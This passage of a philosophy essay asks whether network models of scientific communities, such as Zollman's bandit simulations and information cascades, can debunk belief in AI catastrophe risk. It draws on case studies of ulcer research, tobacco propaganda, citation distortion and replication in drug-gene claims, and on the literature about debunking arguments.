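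It is unclear whether people who worry about AI meet her three conditions. The question is hard in the everyday sense. But many computer scientists have gone on working without sharing the worry, so the wider field has at least one other source of diversity. The condition about rivals looks doubtful for anyone who does experiments, since a researcher who tests whether an AI system deceives its users could get a result that favours either side. That condition better fits someone who encounters only arguments for one conclusion.

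A causal how-possibly explanation can be sound even when its conditions don't hold in the case at hand. So a critic could accept Šešelja's narrowed version of Zollman's result and still have no explanation of belief in AI risk.

### What is an unvalidated model worth?

Nobody appears to have validated a network model against data on the AI risk community. Philosophers of modelling differ over how much this matters.

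Rosenstock and colleagues think that how-possibly models in the strict sense need very little checking. Their example is Brian Skyrms's reply to W. V. O. Quine. Quine had argued that words cannot acquire meaning by convention unless people already have a language in which to agree on the conventions. Skyrms built models in which simple learning and evolution produce meaningful signals without any prior agreement. One such model is enough to answer Quine, however unrealistic it is, because he had claimed that this was impossible.

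Rosenstock and colleagues describe Zollman's models as "how-potentially" modelling rather than putting them in this category, because Zollman and the philosophers who cite him write about scientists and their communities and draw tentative lessons for them. How-potentially modelling draws attention to something that might occur in real communities and may deserve further research. The case for that research is stronger if the result is reasonably robust, or if we have good reason to think that the model's conditions hold in the real world. Applied to AI, Zollman's result would be a reason to study who passes evidence to whom, but not a substitute for that study.

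Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, deny that these models can be defended as how-possibly explanations. (They attribute that defense to Rosenstock and colleagues, who in fact reject the how-possibly reading of Zollman's work.) They borrow a joke model from Pfleiderer that is meant to explain how much people drink. It leaves out liver disease, drink-driving arrests, lost jobs and every other consequence except the pleasant buzz, and so implies that people should drink during all their waking hours. That result is possible in a world where drinking does no harm, but Frey and Šešelja object that the model doesn't help us infer what would happen to real drinkers if something about their lives changed.

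We can ask the same sort of question about a network account of AI risk belief. If the community had half as many links, would fewer of its members fear an AI catastrophe? We can't use Zollman's model to answer this, because no one knows which of its settings correspond to this community. Frey and Šešelja allow that an idealised model can suggest ideas for research, and that it could become evidence about a historical case after suitable robustness checks. They also discuss Petri Ylikoski and Emrah Aydinonat's view that abstract models contribute indirectly by adding to a menu of possible explanations, though an explanation on the menu may still be wrong.

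Marchionni and Ylikoski, in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation*, show that a successful run alone adds little to an explanation. They discuss a simulation of the fish market in Marseille, where buyers tend to stay loyal to particular sellers and prices differ even though the same people meet every day. The simulation reproduced both patterns, and its designers said that it explained them. Marchionni and Ylikoski think this claim is overstated. The designers had varied only one assumption, so nobody could tell how the outcome depended on the others, or whether quite different assumptions would also have produced it. Joshua Epstein, an advocate of agent-based models, had coined the slogan "if you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it". Macy and Flache replied, "If you don't know how you grew it, you didn't explain it", and Marchionni and Ylikoski agree with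 them.

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021) take a more generous view in *The computational philosophy*. They want philosophers to use simulations for many of the purposes that thought experiments now serve. According to Šešelja's summary of their position, a modeller who only wants to illustrate that something is possible need not validate the model, and can defend it with arguments for its plausibility and simplified historical cases. This treats such models like thought experiments, which no one validates by running an experiment.

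Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020) argue in *Argumentative Landscapes* that we should judge models as parts of arguments and consider related models together. On this approach, we should weigh Zollman's 2007 paper as evidence for step 1 alongside the later models in which agents explore, hesitate or exchange criticism, and in which close links often help. Michelini and Šešelja (2026), in *Epistemology of Agent-Based Modeling*, likewise treat models as tools for argument. They hold that exploration, explanation and prediction are distinct purposes, each with its own standard of evaluation.

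The disagreement shrinks once we ask what the model must establish for a particular argument to work. In the earlier paper *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, Šešelja accepts Zollman's model as a proof of possibility about scientific rationality in the abstract, which is close to what Mayo-Wilson and Zollman want. She asks for more when someone applies a model to the world. Its designer must then establish a link to the real cases, whether the model represents a type of inquiry or one concrete episode, as a simulation of Canadian nanotechnology research does with data from journal publications. Step 3 concerns one concrete community, so even the generous view doesn't justify inferring it from an unvalidated model.

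### What the models refute

An unvalidated model can refute the claim that honest, well-informed people who share all their evidence cannot agree on an error. Zollman's agents report every result truthfully and update by Bayes' rule, yet some groups in which everyone sees everyone else's results abandon the better option. One plausible counterexample is enough because the claim is about what can happen.

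Critics of AI risk belief can legitimately use this result against a defender who argues that so many able people have examined the question in good faith, and discussed it so openly, that they can't all be mistaken. Critics can cite the simulations to reply that all of them could be. This reply is close to Dray's original use of how-possibly explanation, since it removes an apparent impossibility.

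The defender can then make the weaker claim that such people are unlikely to be mistaken, which the simulations don't refute. In the earlier example, an open-minded outsider could still be at least 90% confident in a fully linked group's verdict. The counterexample also doesn't show which agreements are errors, so a critic needs other evidence to show that this particular community is wrong.

### Explaining an error presupposes the error

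Zollman applied his 2010 model to research on stomach ulcers. Doctors had dropped the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers, and returned to it about thirty years later when two researchers found the bacterium responsible. Zollman already knew the profession had gone wrong when he asked how that could have happened, because medical evidence had established the error independently of network theory.

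In the AI case, the critic hopes to conclude that the belief is false, which makes it difficult to choose p. If p is "the community wrongly agrees that AI is dangerous", the critic has assumed the conclusion. If p is only "the community agrees that AI is dangerous", even a correct explanation leaves open whether AI is dangerous.

A critic may be tempted to begin with the neutral version and end with the other, because close links look like a much better explanation of an error than of an agreement. We can put a number on this with a measure of explanatory power by Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger, which Šešelja uses in her lecture to test whether Zollman's model fits the ulcer case. The power of a hypothesis h to explain a fact e is

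(P(h given e) − P(h given not-e)) / (P(h given e) + P(h given not-e))

The result lies between −1 and 1, and zero means that h makes no difference to e.

Suppose there are 400 of Zollman's groups, 200 fully linked and 200 rings, and the new option, B, is better than the old one, A, in 100 of each. At the earlier error rates of 11% and 3%, 11 fully linked groups and 3 rings wrongly agree on A. So 79% of the groups that made this error are fully linked, compared with 49% of the rest. The power of close links to explain the error is about 0.23.

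If we count all the groups that agree on A, whether or not they are right, 111 are fully linked and 103 are rings. Fully linked groups make up 52% of those that agree on A and 48% of those that agree on B, so the explanatory power falls to about 0.04. Almost all the explanatory power came from describing the agreement as wrong, which someone who is neutral about AI risk cannot yet do.

A critic with separate evidence against the belief is in a better position. El Louadi, for instance, argues from the empirical record that belief in near-certain doom is mistaken. If he is right, a network model might help explain how so many people came to hold it. It would also answer readers who hesitate to accept his evidence because they can't see how clever people could have got it wrong. But he would still be relying on the empirical record to show that the belief is wrong.

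A debunking argument tries to show that people would have held a belief whether or not it was true, so it doesn't need to assume that the belief is false. It does need a how-actually explanation of why they hold it. Showing that they might agree because of their network doesn't rule out that the truth played a part.

### Should a known mechanism raise the estimate of error?

The critic can make a more modest reply. We now know of a mechanism that leads honest communities into error, so we should trust a closely linked community somewhat less than before, even if nobody has shown that the mechanism operated there.

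This is right for someone who had thought the mechanism impossible. An outsider might believe that sharing more evidence can never make a group less reliable. She learns that a fully linked group has agreed on A and assumes it has the same error rate as a ring, about 3%. Then she reads Zollman and decides there is a one-in-five chance the group meets his conditions.

Suppose there are 1,000 such groups for which B is better. Of the 200 that meet the conditions, 22 wrongly agree on A. Of the other 800, 24 wrongly agree on A. If another 1,000 groups agree on A because it is better, then 46 of the 1,046 agreements are wrong, or about 4.4%. Learning about the mechanism raised her estimate by about one and a half percentage points. If she had been certain that the group met the conditions, her estimate would have risen to about 10%.

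The increase depends on how likely the conditions are to hold and how much they add to the rate of error when they do. Nobody has measured either quantity for the AI risk community, so any figure would be a guess.

Someone who already believed that close-knit groups can talk themselves into beliefs has less to learn from a network model. People worried about groupthink long before anyone simulated it, and a reader who had already allowed for it shouldn't do so again just because a model illustrates how it could happen.

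Evidence that the case fits the model's conditions would justify a larger change. Within AI research, the model may best fit a narrower question than whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a small group tries a new technique for making AI systems safer, gets disappointing results from a few small tests, and tells everyone, and the whole field then drops the technique. This closely resembles the case of Zollman's doctors, so it would be reasonable to wonder whether the technique deserved another chance. If researchers had abandoned several good techniques this way, they might also be too pessimistic about avoiding a catastrophe. But that would be a claim about particular experiments, which a critic could check.

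The critic might add that the network account deserves some credence simply because it would explain the agreement so well. Roche and Sober say that explanatory merit has no special role in confirming a hypothesis, while Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, argues that it does. Even if Lange is right, any rival that explains the agreement equally well gets the same credit, including the hypothesis that the members found the same arguments convincing for good reasons.

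The modest reply also applies to closely linked groups of people who think the risk is negligible. The two sides contradict each other, so they cannot both become more likely to be wrong. If the mechanism is equally likely to have operated on each side, and their opinions carried equal weight before, then learning about it should make us rely less on both without changing how probable we think each view is. To change that, the critic would need evidence that the mechanism is more likely to have operated among people who worry about AI than among those who don't.

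## What has network research shown about real scientific errors?

In a few cases, researchers have looked for evidence that a network caused or prolonged a real scientific error. The best-known case is peptic ulcers, where there was certainly an error, but the network explanation has held up poorly.

### Did one study end research on ulcer bacteria?

In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people, most of whom had stomach or bowel complaints. He reported finding no bacteria in their stomach linings, but his staining method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria that cause most ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for discovering those bacteria in the 1980s.

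Zollman (2010) blames the long delay on the "widespread acceptance" of Palmer's result. He writes that researchers had been pursuing several approaches until a few years earlier, and that medicine might have done better if fewer people had heard about Palmer's study.

If this is right, a fair number of researchers should still have been studying bacteria just before 1954. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked this by searching the medical database PubMed for English-language articles on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953. They analysed the 162 relevant articles they could get. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those did so in any detail. The string "acid" appeared in 145 of the 162.

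So researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published. At most, he reassured them that they weren't missing much.

Radomski and colleagues list several other reasons why the bacterial theory of ulcers may have lost support. Early researchers blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't reproduce their findings. One of them, Edward Rosenow, looked for the source of infection in and around the mouth and recommended surgically removing infected tissue, which proved dangerous and impractical. Meanwhile, treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. During the Second World War, when ulcers became common among soldiers, many doctors also blamed stress. By then some researchers thought several causes acted together, so their situation differed from that of the agents in the network model, who choose between two slot machines.

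The study covers only English-language articles in one database, and software had labelled 80 of the 186 search results without human supervision, so the search may have missed some papers about bacteria. But a broader search for the same years found only 10 articles mentioning bacteria among 2,579 on peptic ulcers, and most of those 10 were about something else, such as infections after an ulcer had burst. Citation data for the 1950s and 1960s are too sparse to count reliably how many scientists cited Palmer, so no measurement supports Zollman's claim about the reach of Palmer's study.

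A network effect could still have occurred earlier, perhaps when news spread that Rosenow's results had failed to replicate, but nobody has shown that it did.

Zollman's model may not fit the ulcer case even on his own account of it, in which the two hypotheses coexisted for a long time before the wrong one won. Šešelja and her collaborators picked out the simulation runs that followed this pattern and found that dense links helped to explain wrong consensus in general, but not in these runs.

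The network account of the ulcer case therefore remains a how-possibly explanation. It fails as a how-actually explanation because it assumes that Palmer ended an active bacterial research programme, and apparently there was no active programme to end.

Finding a replacement may be difficult. Radomski and colleagues say that a suitable case needs a community that pursued the better hypothesis and then dropped it, mainly because misleading results had spread widely. Usually some scientists keep pursuing the better hypothesis, and a controversy follows. A flawed study that circulates widely also reaches more people who could spot the flaw. In Palmer's case, Freedberg and Barron had already pointed out the problem with the stain in a paper that he cited.

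### What do the tobacco documents add?

The tobacco industry is much better documented. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner 2018) draws on a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who used company documents released through lawsuits in the 1990s.

The heads of six American tobacco companies agreed on a strategy in December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice. They set up a research committee, which sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that promoted favourable studies and questioned the rest. The industry also paid for research and published only the results that suited it. By then, its own scientists had linked smoking to health risks.

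Oreskes and Conway argue that this campaign influenced public opinion. Weatherall and colleagues find that plausible but hard to establish from history alone. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and the industry gave money to politicians, so policy might have changed slowly anyway.

They therefore added two kinds of agent to the bandit model. Policymakers start out doubting that B is the better option, although it is. They run no tests of their own and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and, without faking any, passes on only those that make B look worse.

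A small example shows why this works. Suppose 20 scientists each try B ten times a round, and B succeeds 60% of the time. Each scientist gets two more successes than failures on average, but in a typical round about three scientists will get more failures than successes by chance. If the propagandist sends all of these unlucky results to a policymaker, she sees about nine more failures than successes per round on average. If she also listens to four scientists directly, their results contain on average only eight more successes than failures, so over time she will become convinced that B is worse. If she listens to five, she will probably conclude correctly that B is better.

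In many of the simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, the scientists reached the right answer while the policymakers became almost certain of the wrong one. Policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead. Journalists could also mislead policymakers unintentionally, by trying to cover both sides fairly.

The documents show that a real organisation selected evidence in this way, what it sent, who received it, and that it had reason to know better. The model cannot establish these facts, but it does allow a comparison with a world without the propagandist, though only for simulated policymakers. Neither source shows how much the campaign changed real people's minds, since nobody has fitted the model to data on what they read or believed.

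Weatherall and colleagues call their model "how-potentially" rather than "how-possibly", placing it somewhere between possible and actual, because historians have independent evidence that the industry used such strategies. Šešelja counts it among the models that nobody has evaluated against the case they are supposed to represent. Both positions seem reasonable, because the documents establish that the campaign took place, while the model gives a causal how-possibly explanation of its effect.

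This case also differs from the ulcer story because the scientists in the model were right and their audience was wrong. It gives us reason to worry about people who filter evidence, but little reason to distrust researchers who share all of theirs.

### How did a claim about muscle disease become accepted?

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. At least 200 journal articles called it likely or established that beta amyloid, a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also forms in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, investigated where that confidence came from.

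He searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed beta amyloid or the molecules it comes from in connection with this disease. He collected every statement in them about the claim and every citation given in support. The resulting network had 675 citations, which he classified as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data on the claim.

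Greenberg then traced citation paths, chains of papers in which each paper cites the next. He found 220,553 paths supporting the claim.

The number of citation paths overstates the amount of evidence, because paths multiply much faster than experiments. Suppose a review cites four experiments, and ten later papers cite the review. That makes 14 citations but 54 paths, because each of the ten papers also has a chain through the review to each experiment. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations increased sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive paths increased 777-fold. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of all paths, whereas four papers chosen at random would lie on about 8%.

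At the other end of these chains were ten papers with original data, which Greenberg compared. The four that supported the claim all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

The other six papers weakened or contradicted it. Three came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. In two more, the laboratory that produced the supportive papers found some of the same molecules in patients with other muscle diseases.

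The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, and the six critical ones received 6%. Nobody had published a rebuttal of the contrary data.

Some authors also changed the meaning of what they cited. One experimental paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated without qualification that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations for claims about this timing, nine of them to papers that didn't discuss it. *Micropublications* redraws one of these citation chains and notes that the publications at the base of the chain lack the supporting data a reader would expect.

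In another case, three papers cited a study as confirming the claim even though three of its five patients had shown no trace of the protein. Ten years later, those three citations were part of 7,848 citation chains supporting the claim.

Greenberg found similar problems in grant applications. The US National Institutes of Health released nine funded proposals to him, and eight of them cited the evidence selectively or presented conjecture as fact.

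He also tested what would have happened without the selective citation. In a copy of the network, he changed every supportive statement so that it also acknowledged comparable contrary findings available at the time. He then ran the kind of algorithm search engines use to identify authoritative web pages on the altered network, and five of the six neglected papers now counted as authorities.

Greenberg's study comes closer to a completed debunking than the work on ulcers or tobacco. He has something like a how-actually explanation of why some papers became authorities and others were overlooked, because he observed the conditions in the case itself and altered one of them to see what difference it made.

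He has less support for his inference that belief in the claim would have been evenly balanced without the bias. The algorithm measures how papers cite each other, and two sets of papers can be equally well cited even if one has much better data. Many authors may also not have known about the contrary results. A bibliography doesn't always show how an author learned of a finding. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* describes authors who find an original study through a later paper and then cite only the original.

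Greenberg did no experiments on whether the claim was true, as he says himself. His study weakens the case for it by showing that the apparent support of some 200 articles rests on a few experiments by one laboratory, and by drawing attention to the evidence against it. Beta amyloid could still play a part in the disease. *Amyloid-beta42 is preferentially accumulated in muscle fibers* reports that one form of the protein builds up in muscle fibres. Its researchers used highly specific antibodies, whereas Greenberg had criticised the four supportive papers for using tests that could not distinguish beta amyloid from the protein it comes from.

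### How often are centralised communities wrong?

We can't tell from a single case how often communities of a given kind make mistakes. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, estimated this for biomedical claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene.

They took 51,292 such claims from 3,363 articles and compared them with results from a large programme in which robots measured how genes respond to thousands of compounds. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' experiments showed an effect in the same direction. This is a lenient test, because a random guess would pass about half the time. Across the whole sample, 55.6% of the claims passed.

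To study networks, the researchers narrowed the sample to 2,493 claims that several papers supported and for which the robots' results were consistent across experimental conditions. They called the community working on a claim centralised if a few authors had worked on most of the papers about it, and decentralised if authorship was spread more evenly. They also measured how much the papers' authors overlapped.

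Widely supported claims from decentralised communities were about 45% more likely to replicate than those from centralised ones. Claims from groups with few authors in common were 55% more likely to replicate than claims from a few overlapping teams. A widely supported claim that only a centralised community had studied was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

Single-paper claims replicated about 60% of the time. If we assume the same rate for widely supported claims from centralised communities, the rate for those from decentralised communities is about 87%. Roughly 40 in 100 such claims would then fail to replicate in centralised communities, compared with 13 in 100 in decentralised ones.

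Half of all guesses would pass the test, so passing doesn't show that a claim is true. If true claims always pass and false ones pass half the time, a pass rate of 60% means that only about 20% of the claims are true, and a pass rate of 87% means that about 74% are. The real shares are probably higher, because errors in the robots' data will have made some true claims fail.

Danchev and colleagues counted failures in real scientific communities, which no simulation can do. The error rates in Zollman's model, for example, depend on its settings. But the rates Danchev and colleagues found apply to drug-gene claims, and nobody knows how well they carry over to other subjects.

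These findings also don't directly confirm the Zollman effect, because Zollman attributed error to the number of links, not their unequal distribution. Overlap between authors is closer to Zollman's density. In the drug-gene data, it predicted failure when the researchers considered it alone, but when they considered all their measures together, centralisation and the amount of support in the literature accounted for most of the differences.

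The data also don't show that centralisation caused the failures. Suppose one team publishes a false claim and repeats it in several papers, while other teams test it, fail to confirm it and don't publish. The community around that claim will look centralised because the claim was false. Danchev and colleagues found that when people who wrote the original paper also took part in confirming it, the community around the claim tended to be more centralised. They suggest that outsiders may have taken little interest in such claims, but unpublished negative results would produce the same pattern.

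This may not matter much to someone deciding how far to trust a claim, because centralisation is a warning sign either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to say that the network explains the error. The study found a statistical association across many claims, so it doesn't reach any of Šešelja's grades for a particular claim.

Two papers about the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time when they shared an author and 88.9% of the time when they didn't. Whichever way the causation runs, a second paper from the same group is weaker confirmation than one from researchers outside it, because the group would probably have agreed with its earlier paper anyway.

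*Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (2025) applies a similar measure to whole subfields, calculating how far a few authors dominate each subfield's co-author network. The paper studies how much uncertainty scientists express, so although it repeats the suggestion that centralisation could harm replication, it doesn't test it.

### What do the stronger cases have in common?

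The tobacco, beta amyloid and drug-gene studies all have some record of who relied on whom, and some way to check the claim independently of what the network's members believe.

| Case | Record of who relied on whom | Independent check of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Peptic ulcers | Almost none, since citation data are sparse | Discovery of the bacterium responsible |
| Tobacco | Company documents showing what the industry sent and to whom | Medical research, including the industry's own |
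| Beta amyloid | 675 citations, with the statements they supported | Contrary results from independent laboratories, but no new experiment |
| Drug-gene claims | Shared authors, methods and references | Experiments by robots |

Researchers can know that a community was wrong and still misidentify the reason if they have no record of which sources people relied on, as seems to have happened with ulcers. A record can show that many people relied on the same few sources, but researchers also need an independent check on whether those sources were right. Greenberg's citation counts would look much the same if the four supportive papers had been excellent and the six neglected ones careless, so he had to read all ten to argue that the field had neglected good evidence.

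The tobacco and beta amyloid cases also both involve selective reporting, which is missing from Zollman's model. In both, people passed on the evidence for one side and left out the rest. These cases are good evidence that selective reporting can mislead a community or its audience, but they give much less support to the idea that honest researchers go wrong because they share too much.

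## If a network spread the belief, how much does that weaken it?

Suppose someone did for belief in AI risk what Greenberg did for beta amyloid, and traced the belief in detail to close ties among a small number of people. That would establish step 3 of the argument from network structure. The critic would still have to infer steps 4 and 5, which say that the agreement is no evidence and that the belief is unjustified or false. Philosophers have studied this kind of inference mostly in debates about morality, where the suspected cause is evolution.

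### The form of a debunking argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces such arguments to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Causal premise: X explains why a person believes that p.
2. Epistemic premise: X is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

If X is a coin toss, the argument clearly works. Someone who remembers settling a question by tossing a coin isn't justified in keeping the resulting belief.

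For the causal premise, Kahane requires the off-track process to leave no room for anything that would track the truth. Showing that an irrelevant factor influenced the belief is not enough, because every belief has such factors in its history. With more musical talent, Einstein might never have taken up physics, but that is no objection to relativity. Kahane also discusses the suggestion that Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, the disease might only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe, or he might have found good reasons later and kept the belief because of them.

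A network can play the same role as the skin disease. Suppose Priya hears about AI risk from a friend at a conference, then spends a year reading the technical literature and decides the friend was right. Without the conference, she would never have formed the belief. But the conference doesn't explain her belief in the sense Kahane needs, unless her year of reading made no difference to her conclusion.

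The epistemic premise is also hard to establish for a network. A coin toss has no connection to the truth, but what a network spreads depends on what its members put into it. In Zollman's simulations, most of the fully linked groups found the better option. So a critic who shows that ties among believers spread the belief must still show that whatever started it had little to do with the truth.

Even a successful debunking only undercuts the justification for the belief, without showing that the belief is false. Kahane also points out that both sides of a dispute may have debunking explanations.

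### When should an irrelevant influence worry someone?

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that, in some sense, he accepted it because he had gone to Oxford.

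White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. That memory both causes the belief and supports it. Having gone to Oxford, or having friends who all agree, may cause a belief without supporting it.

In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Vavova says White thinks such discoveries matter only because they reveal disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be bothered because equally able people at Harvard disagree with him, or would if asked. Similarly, learning that a network spread belief in AI risk adds little to the well-known fact that many well-informed computer scientists don't share it. Vavova disagrees, because she thinks the worry is about error and disagreement is only one sign of it. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole population, nobody would dissent, but people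 would still have reason to doubt their beliefs once they found out.

In her main example, you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then write to say that the video contained hidden cues for half the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data compelling. They can't tell you which half you were in.

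Some invented numbers illustrate how far your confidence should fall. Suppose you started out 50% confident that the therapy works. Without the cues, you would have found the data compelling 80% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so before the email you were right to be 80% confident. With the cues, you would have found the data compelling whether or not it works. Since you had an even chance of seeing the cues, the probability of your reaction was 90% if the therapy works and 60% if it doesn't, so your confidence should drop to 60%. If you learned for certain that you had seen the cues, it should drop back to 50%.

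Vavova argues that we can take such discoveries seriously without doubting everything, because only probable error undermines a belief. Any belief might be the product of some bad influence, so if possible error were enough, nobody would be justified in believing anything. Vavova compares two conversations. In one, a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats. In the other, she says that yesterday she tossed a coin to decide whether to put your brain in a vat. Only the second gives you new evidence that you are in trouble, because it makes the error probable.

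Network simulations are like the first conversation, while evidence that the mechanism probably operated in a particular community would be like the email from the experimenters.

Vavova turns this into a principle that you should revise your confidence in a belief, as far as you can, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. "Independent" means that you set aside the belief in question and the arguments for it. So you can't reply to the experimenters that pet therapy works and that you were therefore lucky to end up believing it does. Nor can Cohen reassure himself with the arguments he learned at Oxford. He thought the two universities were equally good at training philosophers, yet they produced opposite views, so at least one of them was leading its students astray. Vavova thinks this plausibly gives him good reason to worry.

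Someone who belongs to the AI risk community can ask the same question. Suppose she thinks that the computer scientists who dismiss the risk are as good at judging such matters as her own community, and that she would have adopted their view if she had joined them. Then she should move towards the middle, and so should the computer scientists. If she has independent evidence that one group is the better judge, such as a record of accurate forecasts, she can give that group more weight.

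Some philosophers hold that the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion, and this seems plausible for estimates of AI risk. If 5% and 20% are both reasonable, it may not matter that someone who holds one estimate would have held the other if she'd had different friends. But Vavova points out that a person can also violate her own standards. Someone does this if she normally wants a track record before she trusts a forecast, but drops that requirement because her friends did.

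### The parallel with evolution and morality

Evolutionary debunkers argue that natural selection gave us our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and that it would have done so whether or not those beliefs were true. In Sharon Street's version, selection shaped what we believe, for instance that we should help our relatives and return favours. In Richard Joyce's version, selection gave us a moral sense because our ancestors did better in the long run by cooperating, and seeing cooperation as a duty stopped them from giving in to short-term temptations.

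Kahane calls the causal premise of such arguments extremely ambitious and far from having the empirical detail it needs. Levy and Levy (2020) go further in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* and argue that the evidence counts against both versions.

They say Joyce's reasoning would equally predict a special sense for prudence, since people who stored food for the winter also had to resist temptation. Cross-cultural studies find that people in one place treat as moral what people elsewhere treat as convention. Brain scans have found no region active in all moral judgements and only in them. They also point out, against Street, that attitudes to slavery and to the position of women have changed within centuries or even decades, which is far too fast for natural selection to explain.

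They also criticise the theoretical models of altruism on which Street relies. Most of these cover only pairs of individuals who are alike except in their strategy, and they explain altruistic behaviour, whereas Street needs to explain beliefs. A critic who uses Zollman's model to explain belief in AI risk has a similar problem, because the model describes agents choosing between two slot machines and the critic needs to explain the beliefs of people who find an argument frightening.

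Kahane replies that it doesn't matter whether any particular evolutionary story is true, as long as some story of that kind is likely to be. Levy and Levy answer that this helps only if a suitable story is available, and they doubt that one is.

Dale (2022), in *The evolution of moral belief*, tries to supply it, and his is the better reply because it meets the evidence directly. He proposes that evolution gave us a general ability to acquire norms, together with biases that make some norms more likely to catch on. His main illustration is incest. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children who grew up together almost never married each other, although nobody had told them not to. Nearly every recorded society has some norm against incest, but the details vary. That variation is a problem for anyone who thinks evolution fixed the content of the norm, and no problem for someone who thinks it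 supplied only an aversion. (Levy and Levy cite later work that questions this explanation of incest avoidance, and Dale grants that other readings of the kibbutz evidence exist.)

To make this reply, Dale has to weaken the causal premise to the claim that natural selection explains most of our moral beliefs to a significant extent. From that premise, a debunker can argue that we should be less confident in those beliefs, but can't dismiss them altogether. Kahane similarly says that if evolution influenced only some of our values, and we can roughly tell how much, the result should be "a proportional lowering of justification".

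A critic of AI risk belief could likewise argue only that close ties increased the number of people who fear AI, which is much easier to show than that nothing else accounts for their fear. This weaker claim is a reason to give their agreement less weight as evidence, but someone would still have to estimate how much less.

The critic could also fall back on the claim that the network *might* explain the belief. Levy and Levy consider this move for evolutionary explanations of belief and find that it leaves only a conditional conclusion: if selection explains the belief, the belief is unjustified. That may be worth knowing, but it gives no one a pressing reason to change their mind.

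The comparison with evolution helps the critic less on the epistemic premise. Levy and Levy consider whether debunkers could replace natural selection with cultural evolution, and object that people who learn from each other may well respond to evidence and consistency. Social learning has served science and mathematics well. A belief that spreads through a network also spreads by social learning, so the critic can't assume that the process is off track.

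### Why a network affects the weight of numbers

The twenty neighbours who criticised the new bakery count as only about two opinions, because they all relied on the same two burnt loaves. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) described a more extreme case, in which a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. A follower is just as likely to agree with the guru when he is wrong as when he is right, so even the agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's own opinion.

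Real followers rarely defer so completely. Jennifer Lackey has argued that people who rely on someone else's word usually still exercise some judgement, because they choose whom to trust and watch for signs that something is wrong. Zach Barnett has proposed weighing people's agreement by how predictable it was in advance. If it was certain that everyone would end up on the same side, their agreement counts as one opinion, but it counts for more if any of them might have dissented.

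Small differences of this kind add up. Suppose each follower would agree with the leader 95% of the time when he is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong. One follower's agreement is weak evidence, since it multiplies the odds that the leader is right by only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. But if nineteen followers judge independently and all agree, together they multiply the odds by about 26.

So it matters a good deal whether a follower could have disagreed. Bengio, Gebru's main example of influence, had the expertise to find fault with what Tegmark told him. His agreement is therefore some evidence for the belief, by Barnett's test.

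### What a herd of twenty is worth

In some groups, however, followers add almost no evidence even though everyone reasons perfectly. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

Twenty people answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Before answering, each receives a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each also hears the earlier answers, but not the signals behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

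Suppose the right answer is yes. The first person follows her signal, so she says yes with probability 0.7. If she does, the second person says yes when his signal agrees (0.7), or when it disagrees and the coin comes up yes (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). His probability of saying yes is then 0.85, so the chance that both say yes is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. By the same reasoning, the chance that both say no is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. They disagree in the remaining 0.21 of cases.

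If the first two people have both said yes, the third will say yes whatever her own signal is. Even if her signal is no, it only cancels the first person's signal, and the second person's answer still leaves the evidence slightly in favour of yes. Because she would have said yes either way, the fourth person learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was, so he says yes too, and so does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, and the group it produces is often called a herd.

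If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. Eventually a pair will agree, and the chance that they are right is 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%, which means about 25% of herds are wrong.

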